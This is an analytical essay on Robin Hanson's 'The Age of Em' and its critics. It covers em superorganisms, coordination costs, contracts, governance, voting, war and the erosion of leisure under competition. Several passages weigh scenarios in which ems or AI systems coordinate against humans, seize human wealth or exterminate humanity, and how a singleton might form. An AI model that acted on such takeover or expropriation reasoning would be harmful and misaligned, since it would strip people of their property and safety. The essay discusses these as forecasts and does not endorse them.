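Against the general argument, he pointed out that successful groups mostly enforce loyalty on small scales. The parts of an animal's brain have more consistent aims than the members of a family or species, and a firm is more united than a nation. He also doubted that shared values are enough for coordination, writing that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". For example, two fire crews that both want to save the town can still drive to the same fire. A commenter under the post added that the outcome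 depends on which values the copies share. Copies of a selfish person, for instance, would each put their own interests first.

Hanson guessed that Shulman thought of values as a small file, which would take almost no space to store in every part of a large mind. If values are mixed up with skills and habits, a part that adapts to local conditions may come to want something different, and it could take a lot of work to find and remove the differences. One reader objected that the parts of a future system would be in constant contact. Hanson replied that he only meant nobody could predict one part perfectly from the others. That is a much weaker claim, since a group can survive many small disagreements. Hanson's point about values also applies less to ems than to other minds, because copying an em copies its whole mind, so its values don't need to be separated from the rest.

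Hanson's best objection is that if every worker is a short-lived copy of one em, none can adapt to a particular job. The em that is best on average across many jobs will probably be worse at each than the best specialist, and copies that do specialise may have no way to combine what they have learned. If Shulman is right that a modest advantage is enough to price a competitor out of existence, specialists would drive a superorganism of generalists out of one trade after another.

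Shulman's paper gives a partial answer, which is that a group can save a new state after a copy has learned a job. It could keep a hundred templates, one for each trade, and start every worker from one of them. The templates would have different experiences and might drift apart, but the group would have to keep only a hundred ems in agreement instead of millions. Hanson accepted part of this in a note at the end of his post. He expected all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained em and thought they would find it easier to agree, but he saw no reason for that to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

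He also thought that making ems extremely loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because genes and culture have been adapting human minds to loyal teams for a very long time. This is a reasonable guess, but he did not estimate how much worse they would be.

### What contracts can do instead

Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would be enough to achieve most of the gains Shulman expected. Farmers have long gone hungry when their land produced too little, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, without anyone having to share the winners' values. An em could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for itself. This would require some selection for ems who accept such deals peacefully, but much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would require. A clan needs property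 law anyway to protect itself from theft and enslavement by other clans, so it could apply the same law among its members at little extra expense.

Contracts look adequate for long-lived workers, because a failed trainee or an old em can retire to a slow speed. For spurs, that depends on whether ems accept ending. At Alexander's prices, slow retirement costs $10 and an hour at normal speed costs about a cent, so retiring a spur would cost some 900 times as much as an hour-long job. If investments doubled every month along with the em economy, instead of earning the one per cent a year he assumes, a cent would pay for the retirement, but that would still almost double the cost of the job.

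Hanson's ems avoid this expense because they don't mind ending. The reviewer in Reason doubted this and saw "a huge potential source of conflict", since each spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. If Hanson is right, a superorganism's willingness to delete its members gives it little advantage over ordinary ems. If the reviewer is right, that willingness is rare and very valuable, and the few groups that have it could take over most short jobs. That could be a large part of the em economy, since Hanson expects spurs to do most of its work.

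He concluded that em organisations might be somewhat larger than today's but far smaller than a civilisation. The post didn't discuss the treaty scheme, and showing that one clan will stay small doesn't answer it.

In an online discussion of Hanson's post, Shulman, who had explored what would follow if emulation arrived before other AI, said he thought it probably wouldn't. When someone suggested that a cosmic version of a monopolies commission might stop any group from becoming too large, he answered that a commission able to overcome any local challenge would itself be a singleton. These comments don't address Hanson's points about specialisation and contracts.

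### Firms whose workers all want the same thing

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Big firms can spread fixed costs over more output, but their coordination costs grow faster than their workforce, which eventually stops them from growing. Dai thinks much of this cost arises because people want different things, so they can't ask each other for information and trust the answer. If a monopolist asked customers how much they valued its product and charged them a penny less, they would name a low figure. Copies of one AI that share aims could answer honestly.

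It matters a lot how far the loss per colleague falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm needs equipment that costs $20,000 a day, whatever the firm's size, and each worker loses 2 cents' worth of time a day for every colleague. In a firm whose workers all want the same thing, the loss per colleague is a hundredth of that.

| Workers | Equipment, per worker | Coordination, ordinary firm | Total, ordinary firm | Coordination, shared aims | Total, shared aims |
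|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $2 | $202 | $0.02 | $200.02 |
| 1,000 | $20 | $20 | $40 | $0.20 | $20.20 |
| 10,000 | $2 | $200 | $202 | $2 | $4 |
| 100,000 | $0.20 | $2,000 | $2,000.20 | $20 | $20.20 |

The ordinary firm is cheapest with 1,000 workers and the united firm with 10,000, so a hundredfold fall in coordination costs makes firms only ten times larger. If conflicting aims cause three quarters of those costs and the rest remain, the best size doubles, which is close to Hanson's "somewhat larger scale". The biggest firm is always cheapest only if coordination costs disappear.

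Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling for human-level systems that do what their owners want, but he thought other problems would remain. At large companies, he had struggled because the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not because he disagreed with its aims, and copies might have the same problem. Dai replied that a big firm could let its divisions operate like separate companies, an idea he took from Hanson, while a chief executive looked for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah worried that the divisions would no longer face outside competitors, so nobody would learn which ones were inefficient. Dai answered that each could still keep its own profit and loss accounts.

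By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims hurt firms more than their other problems do. Dai was still somewhat unsure, mainly because Hanson had said that many other factors influence coordination. Dai couldn't find a list of these factors from Hanson and asked him for one, but Hanson didn't answer. Much of the disagreement about superorganisms depends on what those factors are.

Easier coordination can also make firms smaller. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because of the cost of finding prices and negotiating contracts in a market. According to Blockworks' *The Coasean Singularity is nigh*, when websites and email reduced that cost, companies such as Apple, Dell and Nike came to rely on global networks of suppliers. Ems might make dealings between strangers easier. In one of Hanson's examples, two ems from different clans each put a spur into a sealed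 "safe". One spur shows the other its secret evidence, and only a yes or no comes out. The first em can prove that the second would agree with it if the second knew the facts, without revealing them. Clans that could do this would have less need to merge.

Shah expected existing laws to keep companies from becoming too powerful and was more worried about governments. Dai thought countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies are inefficient, and that they would face pressure to allow one if a single AI could run an economy better. He recalled that many Western intellectuals favoured central planning when the Soviet Union looked as if it might outperform market economies, and admitted that the example was also a reason to be wary of predicting from theory.

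Dai partly agreed with Hanson about ems. He thought em superorganisms probably couldn't grow as large as AI ones, because a group that gives each task to the em who does it best ends up with ems who have different values. He expected that an AI could specialise its copies without changing their values, though he thought Shulman's more advanced techniques might bring ems close to that.

### Merging minds

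The specialisation problem would mostly disappear if copies could combine what they had learned. In *Coalescing Minds*, Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola (2012) described artificial connections between brains. A limited connection would only improve communication, but a stronger one might turn several minds into one, the reverse of surgically separating the two halves of a brain. They proposed that this could happen through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work together. People might also share memories without merging permanently.

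Hanson's ems can merge a little, reading the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This should be easiest for copies that have just split, whose brains still correspond cell for cell, and harder as they diverge. Members of a clan would therefore probably merge more easily than strangers. Hanson includes full merging only as a variation on his scenario. If it worked, a lawyer and a plumber from the same clan could pool their skills every evening, and his main argument against large superorganisms would be much weaker.

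The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something like this for AI firms. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines firms in which every AI can "perfectly mind meld" with every other, so that each firm looks like a single intelligence from the outside. Patel assumes that skills can be transferred between copies that have learned different things, which Hanson assumes won't be possible for ems.

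### Arguing from people to copies

On Econlib, Caplan noted that the book often argues by analogy: humans usually do a certain thing in a certain situation, ems are copies of humans, so ems will do it too. Hanson argues the same way when he answers Shulman that loyalty weakens as groups grow. The evidence from firms and nations is extensive, but some of it applies to copies better than the rest. Copies have limited attention, as employees do, so Shah's problem with large and complicated plans should affect them too. The evidence on conflicting aims applies less well, because every human organisation consists of people with different parents and memories, and no employer can return them to last week's state.

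The March 2026 essay *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* recommends that people stop basing arguments about groups of AI agents on analogies to human society, since AI may develop in other directions. Ems would have human minds, so human psychology remains a fair guide to them, but nobody knows how it would work among a million copies of one person.

Evolution provides the only examples of copies cooperating on that scale. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, cite its major transitions in rejecting the idea of a single titanic mind. Shulman also starts from evolution, using multicellular life and insect colonies as examples. A human body is trillions of cells descended from one, and nearly all of them work for the body even when doing so kills them. This is a strong counterexample to the idea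 that loyalty always weakens as copies multiply. But bodies stop growing, mutated cells can become cancerous, and after hundreds of millions of years of such cooperation, many organisms still compete.

Nobody can yet measure how fast ems would drift. Returning workers to a saved template keeps them the same as each other, but the template goes out of date. If a fresh copy needs half an hour to catch up, an eight-hour shift loses 6% of its time and an hour-long task loses half. The clan therefore has to update its template regularly, and the template may change its values as it learns. Every worker would then change with it, so the clan could stay united while moving away from what its founder wanted. It could ask an archived copy of the founder to check each new template, but that copy would first have to learn enough about the present to judge it.

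## Property, government and war among ems

Hanson answered Shulman that contracts and property would give ems most of the benefits of loyalty. But somebody has to enforce the contracts, and weak enforcement would hurt an em more than a person, because a thief can steal the em itself. The world of *The Age of Em* therefore needs courts, police and governments that work well. Hanson has many ideas about how they could work, but he says less about why the strongest government wouldn't take over the others.

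### Owning a mind

Most ems fear mind theft, Hanson writes. A thief can torture the stolen copy or force it to work without pay, and also gains the em's secrets and the training its clan paid for. Hanson expects this crime to cause great moral outrage, and he thinks ems would have many ways to prevent it.

Law enforcement is easier among ems in some ways. To learn what a defendant intended, a court can question a copy he archived before the crime. Police can give a spur full access to someone's private files and have it report only crimes. If each spur ends after reporting, police could search every home in a city without any officer remembering what was in them. Citizens would still have to trust the police to end the spurs and the government not to keep adding to the list of crimes.

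Secure property rights don't determine who owns the ems. The slave-owners in Caplan's scenario would also want strong courts, at least to recover stolen copies. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and a slave as a person for whom someone else holds all three. An em that owes its clan part of its wages has given up some of its income but still controls its actions.

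### Why there are only a few cities

Traffic congestion limits the size of cities today. Ems can meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so Hanson expects them to crowd into a few very large city-states. He also thinks auctions could replace much of the work of city planners. In a combinatorial auction, people bid for whole packages, so a firm could bid for two neighbouring floors and their cooling together if it had no use for one without the others. Such auctions would partly address Caplan's worry that zoning would stifle an em economy, as long as whoever runs the city is willing to hold them.

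In Hanson's account, em firms are larger and better managed than today's. They have bigger market shares but smaller markups, because they compete more on cost than on new products.

With so few cities, there are far fewer pairs that might quarrel or sign a treaty. About two hundred countries form nearly 20,000 pairs, while ten city-states, for example, would form 45. That could make war less frequent and make it much easier for all the cities to agree on a common government.

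### Fast rulers and trusted deputies

A dictator can't oversee everything himself, so he needs deputies, and a deputy with an army is the person most likely to replace him. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems because they would depend less on deputies. He expects em speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, so a ruler one level above his ministers could do eight hours of reading in one of their hours. He could also fill the posts that need the most trust with spurs, which are short-lived copies of himself. A spur that runs the treasury for an afternoon starts with the ruler's aims and has no time to build a following.

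Citizens would have good reason to fear such a ruler. Hanson suggests reassuring them with safes, which are sealed computers. A citizens' representative could send a spur into a safe to go through the ruler's secret files, and only a yes or no on whether he has kept his promises would come out. But the ruler has to agree to this, and the answer covers only what he has done so far. Safes seem most useful where the ruler already needs his citizens' consent.

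Hanson discusses these methods as ways to run a city, but a ruler could use most of them on a larger scale. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth. A ruler running a thousand times faster than a human would wait a little over three minutes for a reply from there, and one running eight thousand times faster would wait almost half an hour. Philip II of Spain ruled Mexico even though he waited months to hear from it. If em cities stay independent of each other, the difficulty of giving orders at a distance probably isn't the reason.

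Another of Hanson's ideas points towards many governments. He expects the em world to select for people who are good at governing copies of themselves. If copies of John manage each other well, their clan will grow at the expense of clans that manage themselves badly, but John may have no special talent for governing anyone else.

Hanson also thinks that competitive clans and cities might commit to governing by decision markets, which are prediction markets about the results of a choice. Suppose a city is deciding whether to build another cooling main. Traders buy and sell claims on the city's future revenue in two markets. Trades in the first market count only if the city builds the main, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. If the price is 104 in the first market and 100 in the second, the city builds the main.

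A city that uses decision markets still has to choose what they should predict. Hanson mentions profit and long-term influence as possible goals. If a city chooses influence, market prices will favour attacking a neighbour whenever traders expect the attack to increase the city's influence, so decision markets make a government better informed but not more peaceful.

### Votes and coalitions

According to Hanson, giving each em one vote works badly, and the low price of extra voters shows why. At Alexander's price of $100 to run an em for a year at human speed, a clan could spend less than $300 to run a million copies at a thousandth of that speed throughout election day, if storing them cost nothing. Each copy would have about a minute and a half to think.

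Hanson considers speed-weighted voting feasible. An em that runs twice as fast would get twice as many votes, so a million copies running at a thousandth of human speed would together have as many votes as one em running at a thousand times human speed. The million copies would also cost as much to run as the one fast em, so a clan would gain no votes by running many slow copies instead. The city would need intrusive monitoring to know how fast each em is running.

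But speed costs money, so this system gives votes to whoever pays for hardware. A critic on Singularity Weblog called the idea of giving some ems a thousand times more voting power extreme laissez-faire ideology posing as social science. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, noted that many people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. These goals are hard to combine when anyone with money can quickly make more voters.

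Speed weighting would also leave humans with almost no say. Ten billion humans would have as many votes as ten million ems running a thousand times faster, and only about 0.01% of all votes in a world with a hundred billion such ems.

Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of em firms and cities. An invented example shows why they would shift. Ten clans with equal votes are dividing up $100. Six form a majority and take about $17 each. The four left out can offer $20 each to two members of the majority and keep $15 each for themselves. The clans excluded from the new majority can then make the same kind of offer, so it is no more stable than the first.

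This makes it hard for any one group to hold a city permanently, but Hanson notes that it also makes lobbying and change costly. He thinks ems may try many policies to curb such coalitions. One possible em institution he lists, random juries of voters, might help because nobody can buy a majority before knowing who will be on the jury. A dominant clan would have reasons to end the bargaining, and residents tired of it might let the clan do so.

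### Who would pay whom

Nobody in Hanson's scenario takes much from the biggest clans just because they are big. *Em Redistribution*, a July 2015 Overcoming Bias post about the book he was finishing, starts from what governments redistribute now. Most political argument about inequality concerns income differences between families in the same nation at the same time. Hanson says this is one of the smallest kinds of inequality, and that in the United States it is only a third as large as the inequality between siblings. Governments transfer little between nations or generations, and almost never take from families with many descendants to help families with few.

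If ems keep these habits, city-states would share little with each other, and each clan would deal with inequality among its own members. Governments would mainly redistribute between clans in the same city, based on average income. Since most wages would be near subsistence, clans' average incomes would differ little, leaving little inequality to correct. Hanson expects the enormous differences in clan size, resources and respect to remain, because he sees little in history to suggest that anyone would reduce them.

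That leaves rival clans and cities as the main check on a clan or city that keeps growing. Hanson presents this as a forecast about redistribution, but it also matters for whether power stays divided.

Ordinary redistribution could have odd results. Suppose Anna pays for three em copies of herself and gives them generous savings, while John has a billion copies who earn barely enough to live on. Taxing rich individuals to help poor ones would take from Anna's copies and give to John's, although John's clan is by far the more successful. Humans would also pay, because they would have much higher incomes than ems. Hanson adds that a welfare system might encourage or even require poor humans to become ems, because ems cost less to support.

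Benefits paid per copy would also encourage clans to make more copies. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom makes the general point that if newcomers draw on a common pool of resources, the population will probably grow until resources run short. Parents who have to pay for their own offspring have a reason to stop earlier.

When Hanson asked Hughes in 2006 which of these groups he wanted to help, Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely". Later in their published debate, Hughes agreed that deciding whether to treat a clan as one very rich individual or a huge number of very poor ones was a serious problem. He suggested a parliament with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. John would then have one vote in the first chamber and a billion in the second. The idea is rough, but it would limit the power of large clans more than anything in *Em Redistribution*.

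Hanson also thinks redistribution between the clans of an em city may depend on how often the city fights large, expensive wars. He bases this on what he considers weak evidence from the last two centuries, when the largest increases in top tax rates mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The top American rate, for example, rose from 15% to 67% in 1917.

### When conquest pays

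Hanson's wage argument assumes that ownership is already settled. A firm that loses its customers closes, and a clan that can't pay for its hardware gives it up. Shulman objected in 2008, in effect, that someone strong enough could take the hardware. Bostrom makes the assumption explicit. As summarized in *Superintelligence 17*, his forecasts of low wages and rich owners apply to a world with little regulation and strong protection of property rights. One reader doubted that such a world would ever become stable, because constant stealing might keep moving resources around.

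Hanson thinks poorer societies may fight more and older people less, and ems are both poor and old. Because ems live in big cities, they may have fewer small wars but more big ones. In a world of ten equal city-states, a war between any two would involve a fifth of the world economy.

Hanson's clearest account of when conquest is worthwhile is a 2022 post about space aliens, *An Alien War Nightmare*, which *Our Future* reprints. The nightmare requires that civilisations take a very long view, that they can move military resources quickly and easily, and that defenders don't have too large an advantage. It also requires governments strong enough to tax the interior to pay for the border, but too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering to a much larger force. Hanson thought fear of an unknown neighbour could then push civilisations into strong central government and waste most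 of their resources. He also noted that where three equal powers meet, two can gain by joining against the third.

Several of these conditions seem more likely for em cities than for countries today. Long-lived ems may well take a long view, especially if they use markets aimed at long-term influence. Strong rulers could tax heavily. Ems could also surrender or flee easily, since they can send their minds elsewhere by cable.

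However, attackers would have trouble moving an army. A ten-hour flight feels like fourteen months to an em running a thousand times faster than a human, and a missile that takes half an hour to arrive gives about three weeks' warning. An em city also depends on its cooling pipes, so it is easier to wreck than to capture in working order.

The gains from conquest depend on what the conqueror wants. If every city doubles in size each month, capturing an equally large neighbour intact gains a city only as much as one more month of peace. If the war stops its growth for two months, the city ends up half as big as it would have been in peace. A city that wants to be rich should therefore keep building. But if there are ten equal cities and all grow equally fast, each keeps a tenth of the world, while a city that conquers a neighbour gets a fifth. Hanson's market reasoning therefore works much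 better for cities that care about wealth than for those that care about rank.

### Whether humans would keep their wealth

Ordinary humans in the em era own a great deal and earn no wages, so they have the most to lose if property rights fail. Hanson's argument for their safety goes back to an early post on Overcoming Bias, where he compared the future to a country one might retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly wants neighbors who respect property. If robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, he wrote, humans could have a long and comfortable future.

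In the book, Hanson hopes that ems will be reluctant to rob or exterminate humans if both rely on the same legal, financial and political systems and have many direct social ties. For example, a human might own shares in an em firm that clans also own shares in. If an em government cancelled the human's shares, every other owner would see that it could cancel theirs too. Clans would then lend and invest less, and the government might lose more than it gained. In his Overcoming Bias post *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that modest savings today and secure property rights tomorrow could keep many descendants alive among much richer neighbours.

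The argument depends on owners fearing that their own property will be taken next. A reader commenting on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Retiring Humans* thought robots might well coordinate against humans, because it is easy to tell who is human. A law that takes property only from humans need not frighten any em. Between 1536 and 1541 Henry VIII closed England's monasteries, took their land and sold much of it. Other English landowners didn't conclude that their own land was at risk, and many of them bought some of the monasteries' land.

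The argument works better for retired ems than for humans. Most long-lived ems can expect to retire one day, as most workers now do, so a clan that robs retirees is also robbing its own future retirees, but no em expects to become a human. Hanson thinks ems would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect.

In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expects relations between ems and humans to get worse. He thinks that within a few em generations, ems would have a radically separate identity and social network. They would vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. He considers genocidal conflict plausible.

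Taking humans' wealth becomes less tempting as their share of the total falls. Suppose humans start with 90% of the world's wealth. If total wealth doubles twelve times in a year while human wealth doubles only ten times, humans end the year with about 22%. Taking that share would still be tempting, since humans would have only 0.01% of the votes.

Hanson advises integrating human and em institutions. This seems sensible, because humans whose savings are mixed with clans' savings are harder to single out. But the advice also suggests that shared institutions won't protect humans unless people deliberately set them up early.

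In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Peter Salib argued that AIs will be less likely to attack humanity if they can make contracts, hold property and sue. By the same reasoning, ems who own property would risk losing it if they overthrew the legal system. Caplan's em slaves own nothing, so the argument gives them no reason to defend anyone's property.

### From many governments to one

Peaceful politics could also produce a singleton, most directly through limits on copying. Hughes wanted such limits, and thought governments could restrict how many uploads anyone makes because potential people had no rights. He also proposed laws against working more than fifty hours a week and a rule that uploads spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves.

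One city can't easily adopt such a rule alone. If its ems spend 30% less of their time on work and its growth slows in proportion, it will double about 8.4 times in a year while its rivals double twelve times. It would end the year about a twelfth as large as a rival that started at the same size. The rule therefore has to cover every city that could become a threat.

Hanson told Hughes that population controls on uploads would have to be far more "Draconian" than China's were at the time. The further a rule pushes wages above their unregulated level, the more people gain by evading it, and the harsher enforcement has to be. If the legal wage is ten times what an em costs to run, an employer with secret copies saves nine tenths of the wage bill. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages more than tenfold, from perhaps $1 a year to $10. He says in the book that the surveillance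 this would take is hard to manage.

This doesn't fit well with the rest of his account. Police spurs that search everything and report only crimes would make surveillance cheaper and less objectionable, and inspectors could use safes to check a rival city without learning its secrets. Computers also need power and cooling, so a city would struggle to hide a large number of illegal copies. Hanson may still be right that ems would not agree to a worldwide limit, but the technical obstacle looks smaller in his world than in ours.

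A body that enforced the limit could also prevent other things. In the 2006 discussion, Russell Wallace proposed asking a friendly, world-controlling AI to keep uploads and humans in separate regions where they couldn't interfere with each other. Hughes replied that anything powerful enough to do this would clearly be monolithic. He saw a choice between a benevolent monarchy and an authority that people could replace, a form of global democratic government. An agency that counts copies would also be monolithic, and would turn Hanson's baseline into his variation with stronger global governance.

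In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a world with several powers after machine minds arrive could still end up with one later. A further breakthrough, such as em researchers building an AI that improves itself, might give one power a decisive lead. He thinks even a short lead could be enough when everything moves so fast. He also considers superorganisms, following Shulman. The powers might also unite by treaty, because they could all gain by ending wars and arms races and by stopping population growth from using up their wealth. The difficulties are checking that everyone complies and agreeing on how to divide the gains.

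Hanson's doubts about a local intelligence explosion apply to the breakthrough but not to the treaty. Ten city-states that fear a big war and can inspect each other well seem better placed to sign a treaty than today's two hundred countries. It is harder to say whether they could agree on how to share the gains, because a city that expects to grow faster than the others has a reason to wait.

### How long the order has to last

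The em era lasts only a year or two, but ems live through millennia in that time. Caplan calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of taking humanity's property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%.

His figure depends on how many generations one counts in a year. A rate of 0.5% per generation adds up to 40% in a year only if the year contains about a hundred generations. Ems at Hanson's typical speed live through a thousand years in that time, or about 33 generations of thirty years. One could also count by economic growth, which would make the year equivalent to about 180 years, the time an industrial economy takes to double twelve times. The table applies Caplan's 0.5% to one calendar year under each method.

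| How to count the year | Human-scale years | Generations | Chance that ems take human property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02% |
| Doublings of the economy | 180 | 6 | 3% |
| Life of an em at a thousand times human speed | 1,000 | 33 | 15% |
| Caplan's estimate | about 3,000 | about 100 | about 40% |

Ems change their minds, form parties and pass laws at the speed they think, so the risk that they vote to cancel human property seems best judged by how many em lifetimes pass. Few governments have lasted for that many lifetimes. The United States constitution has been in force since 1789, and an em at the typical speed would live through that period in less than three months. An attack on humans themselves would need vehicles and weapons, which move no faster for ems than for anyone else. Humans who live far from the em cities may therefore be at less risk of being attacked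 than of losing their savings.

Caplan's calculation also treats the risk in each generation as independent of what happened in earlier ones. But if the law is either durable or fragile, getting through the first twenty generations is a good sign for the next twenty. If Caplan is right that ems drift away from humans, though, the later generations are more dangerous.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give, and that "a reasonable hope" doesn't mean "don't worry". Later in 2016 the two debated at the Soho Forum. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, though he wasn't sure what he had said. Even as an upper limit, 30% is high for an argument that relies on shared institutions being useful.

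Hanson also wrote that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era. This uncertainty matters even more to retired ems. A retired em running at a thousandth of human speed would experience two calendar years as about seventeen hours, so nearly all of its retirement would depend on whether the next era's rulers respect savings from the em era.

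## What unrestrained competition does to ems and humans

Most ems earn about what their hardware costs and have no savings to seize, and many end within hours of starting work. Someone could accept everything Hanson says about wages, clans and courts and still think nobody should want this world. Hanson expects most of its residents to be glad they exist. His critics reply that competition selects for residents who will be glad, and that it could keep changing them until they had lost most of what makes life good.

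### Why Hanson thinks ems would like their lives

Hanson acknowledges that ems work long hours for little pay, but he thinks poverty would hurt them less than it hurts people. As software, they needn't suffer hunger, illness or injury, and a simulated penthouse needn't cost much more than a simulated cell. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes em poverty as free of dirt and cockroaches, with little petty crime or unemployment.

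Hanson also expects most ems to remember successful careers, because employers would mostly copy workers who do well. Most ems would descend from people who enjoy hard work and don't much miss leisure. He therefore thinks they would find their lives worth living.

Memories can be a misleading way to judge a life, as one of Alexander's examples shows. A firm gives one em a holiday every day and makes a thousand copies of it each morning. The copies work for twenty-four hours and then end. Each copy remembers a life of holidays and starts its shift in a good mood, but 1,000 of every 1,001 days these ems live through are working days. Memories of success are unrepresentative in the same way, because the ems who fail also live through their failures, and few later ems remember them.

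Humans grow rich but stop mattering much to the economy. Alexander calls them a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who might spend as much on a cheeseburger as it would take to keep thousands of ems in luxury for life.

Hanson expects many readers to dislike the em future, and allows that those who reject it may be staying true to their core values. But he asks them to look at it first as a typical resident would, and to see what ems enjoy, what they are proud of, and what they would criticise about our era. Our lives would have seemed just as strange to farmers, and farmers' lives to foragers.

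Alexander replies that the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, full employment and little crime. He admits that it is hard to object to ems who love working eighteen hours a day if happiness is the only standard. But he thinks people can know that their values are provincial and still defend them. An em's contentment is good evidence that it isn't suffering but poor evidence that nothing valuable has been lost, because a market that copies only people who don't mind such a life would produce contented ems either way.

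### Traits that stop paying

People evolved to enjoy jokes, music, games and friendship for their own sake because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) questions whether such tastes will stay useful, and describes two futures, both starting from uploads, in which they don't.

In one of them, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the minds that multiply fastest do only intense, repetitive work. They may still be conscious, but they have lost nearly everything that makes consciousness worth having.

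The other future has no conscious minds. Engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different people. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that can rent a good arithmetic module doesn't need to keep its own. Later it rents a language module, and then an executive module that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves cost more to run, so they lose ground to those that rent. Eventually the world may be full of structures far more intricate than a human brain, with nobody there to enjoy the wealth they produce.

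Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons. He also accepts that a mind's modules may have to fit together so closely that human-sized minds remain the most efficient, but he says nobody has good grounds for confidence about this.

Hanson assumes that nobody can extract the part of a brain that is good at arithmetic, so his ems couldn't outsource their minds in this way. The mindless outsourcers would have to come after the em era. The drudgery could start much earlier, because it only requires employers to choose among whole people, as they already do in Hanson's wage argument.

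People today are free to play and still flourish, but this may not be evidence against either future. Bostrom thinks this freedom exists because human wishes don't match what selection rewards. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, and hardly anyone does. Some groups do grow quickly, such as the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, who averaged nine children per woman. Human generations are too slow for such groups to have taken over yet, but uploads can copy themselves immediately, and each copy is already an adult.

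He also considers the hope that art and humour will survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can grow one, and people throw parties and write poems partly for similar reasons. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need in order to reproduce. An auditor might also be able to inspect an upload's abilities directly, as lenders now look at bank statements instead of expensive suits. And some display has no value in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

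### From hard work to pointless work

Alexander illustrates a similar loss with a single company. An idealistic scientist invents a battery for electric cars. The workers who make it are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the workers with robots, the scientist with a design algorithm and the executive with management software, raising its profits each time. Banks run by software replace the shareholders, and the only remaining customers are firms that use the batteries in trucks carrying raw materials to other firms. The economy could still grow and even colonise space, but it would no longer benefit anyone.

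Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from his reading of Nick Land. He thinks Hanson's world is partway there and that tweaks to em brains could take it much further. Hanson suggests that many productive ems might accept a tweak that suppresses sexual desire. Alexander expects employers to add a permanent stimulant that acts only on the brain regions needed for concentration, with no body to suffer side effects. He also notes that the book never discusses wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. An employer who controlled an em's reward centre could make it want nothing except its current task.

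Hanson's argument that subsistence wages remove the profit from slavery doesn't cover this case, because the employer gains by getting more work from the same hardware, however low wages are. Alexander's objection is weaker for jobs that need imagination, because constant concentration might spoil the work. But he also worries that employers in a lightly regulated market could adopt practices that horrify 99% of people by copying the 1% who accept them.

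### How fast the losses would come

Hanson's em era lasts a year or two. Whether that is long enough for evolution to do much depends on how selection works. Suppose that 90% of clans are playful, spending a tenth of their output on things they enjoy, and therefore grow a tenth more slowly than the other 10%, which put everything into growth. The table shows the playful clans' share of the total if the growth-focused clans double every month.

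| Share of output spent on play | Playful clans' share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 63% |
| 30% | 43% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.2% |

Clans with modest pleasures would still be common at the end of the era, but those that spent half their output on play would have almost disappeared.

Hired workers could lose their leisure much sooner, because as soon as a contract ends, an employer can switch to copies of an equally good em who never plays. An em can rest and keep its job only to the extent that it is better than the runner-up. Play would probably last longest among ems who own property and don't have to compete for their next job.

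### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Bostrom calls beings who are conscious and enjoy things for their own sake "eudaemonic". They could lose to competitors by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving in the same numbers while owning an ever smaller share of a growing world. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the resources they failed to get would go to beings that use them only for further growth.

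It would be too late to stop purely growth-driven minds from ever appearing, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as possible. Even without such people, uploads could prevent random mutations by checking every copy for errors, but minds also change as they learn, and preventing that might require a society that bans experiments altogether.

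Bostrom therefore prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support eudaemonic minds. For example, if a playful em's work costs $1.10 and the same work from an em who never plays costs $1, a ten-cent tax on the latter makes them equally attractive to employers. But if only one city adopts the tax, it falls behind its neighbours, as it would if it alone limited working hours. Selection would, in Bostrom's words, "simply reemerge at a higher level". A city that foresaw this might drop the tax before losing anything. Only a singleton, an authority with no rivals, could keep the tax permanently.

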